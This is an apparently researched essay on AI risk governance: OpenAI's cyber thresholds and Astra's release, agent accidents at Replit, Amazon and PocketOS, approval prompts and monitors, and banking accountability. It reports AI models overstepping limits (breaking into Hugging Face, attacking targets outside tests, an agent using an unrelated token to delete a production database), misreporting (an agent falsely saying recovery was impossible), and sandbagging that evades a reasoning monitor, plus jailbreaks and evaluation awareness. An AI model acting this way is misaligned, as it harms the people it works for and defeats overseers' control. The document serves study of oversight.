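Anthropic's leaders restricted Mythos on their own judgment because the company's main policy on catastrophic risk has no threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's equivalent policy has two, and on 7 August 2026 the company announced that Astra, an unreleased model, might have crossed the higher one, Critical. OpenAI's policy for a model at that level was to halt development until it had specified strong enough safeguards. OpenAI released Astra to the public 27 days after the announcement.

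### The two thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model has *High* capability if it makes an existing way to cause such harm significantly more dangerous, and *Critical* capability if it creates an unprecedented one.

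| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity capability (either is enough) | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds unknown flaws and writes working exploits for them in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general goal |
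| What OpenAI must do | Protect the model from theft, and guard against misuse and against harmful actions the model takes by itself | Halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
| When | Theft protection during development, the rest before public release or large-scale internal use | During development, even if it plans no release |

The Critical rules start earlier because such a model could do serious damage before any customer uses it. Someone might steal it, or it might attack other computers during training.

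In 2025 OpenAI had not yet defined the Critical standard. The framework gives examples of safeguards for High models only, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical. A commentary from the time, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, also noted that the response to a Critical model was still unspecified. The halt would therefore last until OpenAI wrote its own standard. The framework set no minimum length for the halt and did not require outside approval of the standard.

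OpenAI assesses a model's capability with its refusals largely switched off, to approximate what a determined attacker could get from it. Staff weigh test scores along with other evidence when deciding whether the model has crossed a threshold. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for complying with California and EU law, the company's practice has been to treat the threshold as crossed when it cannot rule that out.

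### The chain of decision

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, reviews the test results and safeguards, then recommends what to do. The decision owner is "OpenAI Leadership", which the Preparedness Framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can demand information. The board may reverse the decisions.

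The advisory group has little independence from the person it advises. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who has the final say within the group. Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster" under the framework. This makes it clear who is responsible, but only the board can overrule a chief executive who wants to proceed.

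### From the Hugging Face incident to the August pause

Before the Astra announcement, OpenAI was internally testing the hacking skills of another unreleased model when the model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. OpenAI immediately suspended research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which runs could resume.

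OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's tool use. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the government of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

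On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for the latest models OpenAI planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI had also isolated risky work more thoroughly from the internet and its own networks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023.

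The new monitoring includes an unusually clear rule for stopping work. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity. If the activity has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to safety, security and research staff, who have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. Most stop rules in other industries require someone to show that something is wrong, but this one applies even when staff are unsure. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

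### Limits on testing

The Hugging Face incident showed that testing whether a system is safe to use can itself do harm, although companies usually assume it won't. The model was under weaker control in the laboratory than it would have been in public use. OpenAI concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. Its internal monitoring had focused on the work the company considered riskiest and did not cover every run that used tools.

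Other organisations also had this problem. Axios reported that Anthropic found its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, describes a similar case at Meta, where an outside testing company had set up the test incorrectly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for such dangers, disclosed that AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its routine tests.

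Telling a model to stay within the test reduces breaches but doesn't prevent them all. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which everything, including the internet, was simulated. When the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. If real tests went the same way, a laboratory running 1,000 tests a day would still have about four breaches. Astra often suspected that the exercise was a simulation, so it might behave differently on a real network. Even so, a laboratory needs to cut the internet connection as well as give written instructions.

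OpenAI's own tests were more favourable. The company placed a tempting target beside some of its hardest hacking problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, attacked the target in more than half of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. AISI, however, found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models in its simulations. The two tests gave models different opportunities for misconduct, and a model that passes one may fail the other. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended Astra's system card to stress that a lack of failures in these tests does not show that the model is reliable elsewhere.

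### The release on 3 September

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first Critical model and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. The model came out two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

In the system card, OpenAI identifies who approved the launch only by role. It writes that an internal report on the safeguards informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and leadership's determination that the safeguards were sufficient. Under the framework, "leadership" means either Altman, as chief executive, or someone Altman designated. The sentence about the approval does not mention the board's committee.

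OpenAI released Astra to its own staff in stages. The model had to pass alignment tests, which check whether it behaves as intended, and then had a period of restricted use before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. The public version refuses many hacking requests, and separate AI systems check for any it fails to refuse. Another monitor looks for signs that Astra is exceeding the user's instructions when it uses tools. In most products, this monitor can pause or end the task.

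OpenAI initially opened the most advanced cybersecurity work only to a small group of testers, and planned to add vetted defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version completed 2.4% of requests to write an exploit demonstrating a flaw, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue. As with Mythos, much of the protection therefore depends on controlling who has access.

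The safeguards still have gaps. Without the separate checks, Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests written to trick it, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside companies tested the full set of safeguards and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and added protections against them before release.

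Apollo Research, an outside group that studies deception by AI models, had only three days to test Astra. In about half of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's output included statements that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way about how Astra would normally behave.

### Was Astra really Critical?

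OpenAI's strongest evidence came from tests on real software, in which its experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a widely used web browser. The experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official version. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

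These results are impressive, but the first part of the Critical definition requires exploits in "many" such systems. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases but recorded no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on its hard challenges rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with Astra, but neither model solved any in the top category. OpenAI could have used those results to argue that Astra was only High, but it took the more cautious reading.

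Later evidence supports that decision. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. AISI had not deliberately planted a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, the quickest taking 5 hours 18 minutes and costing about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

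AISI switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards. This is the right test for judging the threshold, which concerns what a model can do, but it does not show how well the public version is protected. The task was also easier than attacking a real company because no defenders were watching the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least 78%, with 95% confidence, but only on this network under these conditions.

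In AISI's view, the result supports the Critical rating for both models. It fits the second part of the definition, which covers attacking well-defended targets when given a general goal, better than anything Irregular found. But it came three months after the release, so it can't have influenced OpenAI's decision.

Future thresholds may be harder to judge. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading the model's reasoning detected less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. This does not show that Astra would do the same unprompted. But OpenAI also relies on test scores when it places Astra below the High threshold for speeding up AI research, and a low score is less reassuring if the model can hide its ability.

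### Did the threshold change what OpenAI did?

OpenAI would probably have paused training for two weeks even if its framework had contained no Critical threshold, so the pause is limited evidence for the threshold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing at Critical, and calls this the first time the company had paused development over safety. But the pause was already over when OpenAI described it on 18 August, so it must have begun by 4 August, at least two days before the Astra finding. In September, OpenAI said it had paused after the Hugging Face incident to improve the security of its training systems.

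The threshold's effect is clearer in the rules OpenAI added because of the Astra finding. After the incident, OpenAI required monitoring whenever it trained or evaluated a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools. After the finding of 6 August, it extended this to everything Astra did with tools. It also applied its strictest security requirements to all work on Astra and to its other cybersecurity work, citing Astra's possible Critical capability. The finding also delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but OpenAI has not published the original release date, so outsiders can't tell by how much.

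OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra, however. Smaller training runs continued under tighter controls, and the large run resumed four days before the company publicly confirmed that the model was Critical. OpenAI could argue that by then it had specified the safeguards required to end the halt. Its 1 September post describes Astra's protections in detail but does not set a general Critical standard for the next model to meet. Without one, outsiders can't check whether OpenAI met the condition for ending the halt or decided for itself that it had done enough.

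Leadership could have gone ahead anyway, because it makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. It also has the final say on changes to the framework. The framework lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, provided OpenAI says so publicly and stays more protective than the competitor. OpenAI did not rely on that exception in its August and September posts.

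The written threshold did make it harder for OpenAI to go ahead quietly. OpenAI had promised to publish its test results and its reasons for each major release, so to go ahead it would have had to either hide Astra's abilities or explain why it was ignoring its own rule. Hiding them would have required many employees to keep silent.

### Concerns outside the chain of command

Under the framework, any employee may report a suspected violation through an internal procedure, and OpenAI promises to investigate. Employees may also ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation. Both processes are internal, so they are of limited use to an employee who thinks the company's leadership is wrong.

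On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reports both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job.

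Parts of both accounts could be true. A researcher might have had good reason to talk to METR and still have shared something that company policy did not allow. Outsiders cannot tell without knowing what the researchers shared and what their instructions were. Whichever account is right, the dismissals may discourage other staff. The three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the case had already discouraged open disagreement on safety. An employee who is unsure which conversations with an outside evaluator are allowed now has a strong reason to avoid them.

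About five weeks later OpenAI announced agreements for four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to work inside the company. Under the terms in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes its findings independently. OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

This lets concerns reach people outside the company without an employee risking their job. Assessors who are already inside should also learn more than Apollo could in three days. But they can examine only what their scope covers, and publishing a finding does not stop a release. Delays in publishing could also matter a great deal. Astra went from a suspected Critical model to a public product in under four weeks, so a one-month delay would have held back an assessor's warning until after the launch.

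## Coding agents with access to live systems

When written instructions are not enough to contain a model, as with Astra, a laboratory can cut the model's internet connection. Companies that use AI to write software have a harder choice, because a *coding agent*, which reads files, writes code and runs commands, becomes more useful as it gains access to more of their systems. These may include *production*, the live version that customers use. In the two best-documented accidents, the agent's written instructions should have prevented the damage, but its access let it delete a live database.

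### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software. The app was a front end for a database of business contacts. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reports that after nine days Lemkin told the agent to freeze the code, and later found that it had erased the database. Fortune (2025) reports that the lost data covered more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

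Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze" in writing, and SFist (2025) reports that the agent also had a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". But the freeze was only a message to the agent, which kept its access to the database. Replit's apps at the time used one database for both development and live customer data, according to a company announcement that PulseAugur quotes. An agent with permission to change development data could therefore also delete live customer data.

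The agent then told Lemkin that recovery was impossible, but Replit did recover the data. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback feature that covered database changes. Lemkin had relied on the agent for information about damage it had caused, when the documentation or Replit's staff would have been a better source.

Replit responded by giving each app separate development and production databases, with changes tested on the development one by default (Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*). It also gave the agent access to its documentation and introduced Plan Mode, which lets users discuss a project without the agent changing any code. The separate databases are the most important change because they protect live data even from an agent that ignores instructions, as long as it cannot access the production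 database. The two databases are still separate and, according to Replit's current documentation, run on different companies' infrastructure.

### Amazon's disputed outages

In mid-December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, was disrupted for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, the company's coding agent, change a system. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured access role, and said the same thing could have happened with any tool. It added that the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the problem.

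The two accounts mostly agree on the facts relevant to control. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineer operating them, and that nobody else had to approve the changes. Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that this engineer had broader permissions than expected. A narrower role or a second approver could have prevented the disruption, whether the engineer or the agent made the error. An engineer with the same access could have deleted the environment by hand, as Amazon says, but may have been less likely to do so.

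Employees also described an earlier outage involving another Amazon AI tool. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the fault affected an internal system, but too little is public to count this outage as a second case.

A separate dispute followed a run of outages on Amazon's retail website in March 2026. The Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document. The first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. According to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), someone removed that reference before the meeting the document was written for. Amazon replied that none of the recent incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an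 AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

If Amazon's account is right, restricting the tool's access to live systems would not have helped, because a person made the change. Amazon also acknowledged that its systems had let the engineer's error spread further than it should have. A staged release can limit such damage regardless of where the error came from.

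### Amazon's rule on senior approval

According to the Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, Amazon senior vice president Dave Treadwell told staff that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false.

Other reports, also based on internal documents, describe a broader rule. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* says that engineers temporarily had to get extra approvals, document their changes and pass automated reliability checks for about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. This could be consistent with Amazon's denial if the rule applied to all changes to those systems, including ones made without AI. Amazon has confirmed a different measure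 at AWS, which made peer review mandatory for production access after the December disruption.

These accounts date from the start of the reset and include no results. The reset should have ended around June. A fall in outages would not prove that the extra approvals worked, because Amazon introduced the automated checks at the same time. Amazon could get better evidence by comparing outages in the 335 systems with outages in similar systems outside the reset, before and after March.

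### The PocketOS deletion

A more serious incident, and a better documented one, happened on Friday 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. Both the customer and its hosting company, Railway, published detailed accounts. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in Cursor, a code editor. It was working in *staging*, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that a login credential didn't match. PocketOS's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what it did next:

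1. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume.
2. It searched for an access token, a password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains.
3. It used the token to send Railway a deletion request. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds and removed the backups as well.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

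When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken. This "confession" is weak evidence of its reasons, because a language model can write a plausible explanation of almost anything afterwards. But the confession does quote one of the written rules, which barred "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Deleting a storage volume is not a command in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, so the rule's wording did not cover the deletion, even though its purpose clearly did. Anyone who tries to list every forbidden action will leave similar gaps.

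A token that worked only for domains, or only in staging, could have prevented the loss. Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, writes that narrower tokens existed but that the company's process did not make clear which one to choose. Crane disputes this, writing that every token had full authority. The tokens Abdelwahab describes would have limited the agent to certain projects or environments, but Crane also wanted tokens limited to particular operations.

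Railway could also have delayed the deletion. Its website already gave users 48 hours to undo one, but requests sent directly by software took effect immediately. Another customer had lost a volume this way on 13 April, and a Railway employee replied by pointing to the documentation's warning that such deletions were permanent (*Postgress volume lost*). After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to software requests. Crane noticed the deletion and contacted the company within ten minutes, so the delay would have left plenty of time to reverse it.

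### Limits in words and limits in access

| Limit in words | Corresponding limit in access |
|---|---|
| "The code is frozen" | Suspend the agent's permission to make changes |
| "Work only in staging" | Give the agent credentials that fail everywhere else |
| "Never delete data without asking" | Hold every deletion for 48 hours |
| "Back up the data first" | Keep backups where the agent's credentials can't delete them |

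Limiting access has drawbacks. An agent without access to production can't fix a fault there overnight. Someone also has to set up each permission, and pressure to save time leads people to grant too many, as happened with the PocketOS token. Users also can't express everything they want through access controls. An agent with permission to edit a file can still edit it badly, and keeping its changes small requires an instruction. Companies therefore need both access controls and instructions, but they should not rely on instructions to prevent damage they can't repair.

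### Approval prompts

Many coding agents ask a person for approval before they act. An approval prompt is an escalation threshold based on the type of action, not on the system's confidence. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked by default before every file change and every command (Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*). A long task could produce dozens of prompts, nearly all for harmless steps.

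Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had put the figure at 93% in March. A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading the prompts, because an attentive user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe. By June 2026, however, 62% of users had at some point switched off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

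Experienced users give coding agents more freedom. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic used a privacy-preserving tool to analyse millions of interactions. Its figures on automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025. According to Blockchain News, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over the same range, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from about 5% to 9%.

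Experienced users may therefore be supervising the agent as it works instead of approving its actions in advance. This is reasonable when a mistake takes several minutes to develop, but nobody could have interrupted the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of experience. People who complete 750 sessions in a few months are probably heavier users who do different work from those who stop after ten, and Anthropic notes that some may have set up the product to suit a preference they already had.

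### An experiment with planted commands

Anthropic also tested whether people read the prompts. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company and gave them coding work in an artificial environment. Partway through each session, a prompt showing a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary one. The testers knew that researchers were evaluating them but didn't know which behaviour the researchers were measuring.

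Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, whereas experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of planted errors. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Repeated prompts may have worn down testers' attention, but the testers who saw that many prompts may also have been the ones who worked fastest or read least.

The testers had no data of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than an engineer working on a company database. They also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful, and real mistakes can be harder to spot than an obviously dangerous command. The true rate for engineers could be well above or below 13.6%, but it would have to be several times higher for a prompt to be a dependable safeguard.

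Anthropic ran the same commands through *auto mode*, in which a separate AI system checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks any that look dangerous. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%). The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so requiring both checks would have raised the total to 943 (89.6%). Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, because auto mode lets customers leave its agents running for longer.

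The checking system receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence what it approves. After three blocked commands in a row or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and ask the user. The user therefore reviews a few suspicious cases instead of every routine one.

Auto mode did somewhat worse on real mistakes. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 actions from its own employees' sessions, in each of which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. It missed nine (17%), but the sample was so small that the 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the system detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Auto mode also blocked 40 of 10,000 ordinary actions (0.4%).

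Evidence from customers supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so users who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

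### Asking about everything or only about what can't be undone

An example with invented numbers shows why fewer prompts can prevent more harm. An agent makes 100 requests a day, one of which is harmful, so it makes 100 harmful requests in 100 days. The reviewer has time to read ten requests a day and approves the rest unread. The reviewer has a 90% chance of refusing a harmful request after reading it. The reviewer therefore reads every request when there are ten a day, half when there are 20, and a tenth when there are 100.

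Of the 100 harmful requests, 80 would cause irreversible damage, such as deleting data with no backup. The other 20 would cause damage the company could undo, such as breaking a file that has a saved earlier version. If the agent asks only before irreversible actions, the reviewer sees about eight requests a day.

| When the agent asks | Requests per day | Irreversible harm allowed (out of 80) | Reversible harm allowed (out of 20) |
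|---|---|---|---|
| Before every action | 100 | 73 | 18 |
| Only before irreversible actions | About 8 | 8 | 20 |
| The same, but it fails to recognise half of the harmful ones | About 8 | 44 | 20 |

Asking less often prevents 65 more irreversible mistakes but allows two more reversible ones. The third row covers mistakes like the one at PocketOS, where the agent apparently mistook a production volume for a test one. Even with such mistakes, asking selectively works better than asking about everything, unless the agent recognises fewer than about one in ten of the harmful irreversible actions.

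A reviewer who reads all 100 requests carefully, however, would allow only eight irreversible mistakes and two reversible ones, and would be much worse off switching to a system that recognises half of the dangerous actions. Anthropic similarly concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully.

A company can also reduce the number of irreversible actions. Railway's 48-hour delay lets a customer undo the deletion of a volume, so deletion needs a prompt less urgently. The delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion within 48 hours. Actions that a delay can't reverse, such as an agent publishing a password, still need a prompt or a complete block. For instance, Anthropic designed the checking system in auto mode never to approve sending a company's code or passwords outside the company. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or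 run the command personally.

### GitHub's ladder for agent workflows

GitHub, which hosts software projects, publishes *Safe Rollout*, a guide to giving an agent more freedom in four steps, each of which tests something different. The guide covers automated workflows, in which an agent might sort incoming bug reports and close duplicates.

| Step | What the agent does with a duplicate bug report | What the step tests |
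|---|---|---|
| Report only | Lists it in a summary | Whether the agent's findings are correct and useful |
| Staged | Shows that it would close the report, and waits | Whether its proposed actions are sensible |
| Shadow evaluation | Closes a copy in a separate test project | Whether the action works properly when carried out |
| Direct writes | Closes the real report | What happens when users meet the result |

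Unlike the silent mode of the hospital trials, GitHub's shadow evaluation lets the agent act, but only on a disposable copy. This can reveal faults that a preview can't, such as two runs of the agent posting the same comment or a permission that gives access to the wrong project. GitHub considers the extra step unnecessary if the main risk is poor judgment, because people can assess the agent's judgment from the previews.

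The agent must have no way to reach the live system from the copy. PocketOS's agent was working in a test environment when it found a token and used it to get into production. During the shadow step, a team could leave a dummy token in a file to see whether the agent tries to use it.

GitHub also advises teams to save each prediction when the agent makes it and to record who later corrected it. If an employee reopens a bug report that the agent closed, the agent was probably wrong, but a correction by another automated tool may itself be a mistake. Teams need these records to calculate an error rate for deciding when to move up a step. GitHub sets no pass mark for that decision and leaves each team to judge when a workflow is "trusted enough".

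GitHub's guidance reports no measurements of the ladder's effect on errors or outages. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from Claude Code, where users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before starting work and 3% of individual requests. People therefore seem to engage more with a preview of a whole task than with a stream of single steps. But users may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the 39% doesn't show that previews catch more dangerous actions.

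A company with many software projects could test the ladder by randomly choosing which projects use it and which let the agent make direct changes from the start. Serious accidents would be too rare to compare, but the company could measure the share of the agent's live changes that people later reversed. If the ladder cut that share from 4% to 2%, about 1,100 changes from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The company would need more changes if mistakes clustered in a few projects.

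## Named responsible people in banks and US federal agencies

GitHub leaves each team to judge when to give an agent more freedom. Bank regulators want to know who makes that judgment, as does the US government in its instructions to its own agencies. Naming someone could help because staff who notice a fault know whom to tell, and because the named person may take more care if others can later demand an explanation. The first benefit needs little proof, but researchers have tested the second with mixed results.

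### Model risk management

A large bank uses hundreds of models, for instance to estimate how likely a borrower is to default. *Model risk* is the risk of loss when a model is wrong or when someone uses it for a job it doesn't suit. In April 2011 two US regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued guidance on managing this risk. The Federal Reserve numbered the guidance SR 11-7.

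Suppose a bank has a model that scores applicants for car loans. Under the 2011 guidance, the bank lists it in an inventory with its purpose, any restrictions on its use, the people responsible for it and the dates of its validation. The model's owner, usually in the department that makes the loans, is accountable for how the bank uses it. A validator, who did not build the model and has no stake in its approval, checks its logic and data and compares its predictions with what borrowers later did. The mortgage department would need separate approval to use the model. If the bank needs the model before the validator has finished, it can record an exception, tell senior managers and limit the model's use in the meantime.

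The regulators called the validator's job "effective challenge" and wrote that it depends on incentives, competence and influence. JPMorgan lacked some of these in January 2012, when it approved a new model of how much one of its trading portfolios could lose in a day. The new model halved the estimated risk. The bank's own investigation found that the unit holding the portfolio had pressed the reviewers to hurry, and that they may have missed problems as a result. One spreadsheet divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, so its result was half the correct value. The portfolio lost more than $6 billion, though the faulty model was only one of the causes.

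### What the 2026 guidance leaves out

On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 model risk guidance. The new version, summarised in OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), still covers validation, monitoring, clear roles and models bought from suppliers. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for ignoring it. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, in *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), describes the change as a move to principles and greater flexibility.

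The new guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing. It still covers a machine-learning model that estimates the chance of card fraud, because the model uses statistical methods to turn data into a number, but it doesn't cover a chatbot that answers customers' complaints or an agent that moves their money. Banks must still obey consumer protection and other laws when they use the excluded systems, but American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* points out that they must work out the risk management themselves.

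The speed of change is a good reason not to prescribe detailed tests for AI agents, but a weaker reason to leave out the basic requirements, because a bank can list each agent and name its owner however the technology develops. The agencies said in April that they would soon ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative AI and agents.

### The UK's Senior Managers Regime

British banking rules assign the duty to a person instead of a model. In 2013 a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped punishment behind an "accountability firewall of collective responsibility", according to Mondaq's *Has the FCA made individual responsibility in banking a reality*. Regulators could not hold any individual responsible for a decision made by a whole committee. Since March 2016 banks have had to tell regulators in writing what each senior manager is responsible for,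 and the regime has spread to most other financial firms.

To punish a manager for a firm's breach, a regulator must show that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for that part of the business, and that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Regulators can impose unlimited fines and ban people from the industry. A senior manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail can go to prison for up to seven years.

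Regulators have rarely used these powers. In reply to a freedom of information request, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, said that of 30 completed investigations into senior managers since January 2022, two led to a fine or public censure and 28 to no formal action. Another 23 were still open. Only six of these mainly concerned a senior manager's failings or weak systems and controls, the categories most likely to cover a badly supervised AI system. Most of the others concerned matters such as dishonesty, fraud and misleading statements.

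In 2018, Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, paid the first fine under the conduct rules of the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR). He was fined more than £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower, according to GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR*. JD Supra's *Former chief executive of bank fined* reports that a later fine of £118,808 on the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank was only the third successful case of this kind and the second about reasonable steps.

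The first case about reasonable steps is the closest to an AI deployment. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, most of them in a single weekend, and up to 1.9 million people lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready to run the system. TSB had already paid £48.65 million in fines. A manager who accepts an AI supplier's word that its model is ready could face the same criticism.

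The regime may be working despite the small number of penalties. Managers may be taking more care, and an investigation that lasts for years is unpleasant even if it ends in no action. But there would also be few penalties if regulators found it too hard to prove that managers had not taken reasonable steps. When the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) proposed the regime, they predicted that it "should have a positive impact on individual behaviour". In the PRA's 2020 evaluation, about 95% of the firms surveyed agreed that it had. However, firms have a reason to give their own regulator favourable answers, and the evaluation had no comparison group. The government now aims to halve the regime's burden while keeping individual accountability "robust", according to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime*.

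### Reasonable steps with an AI system

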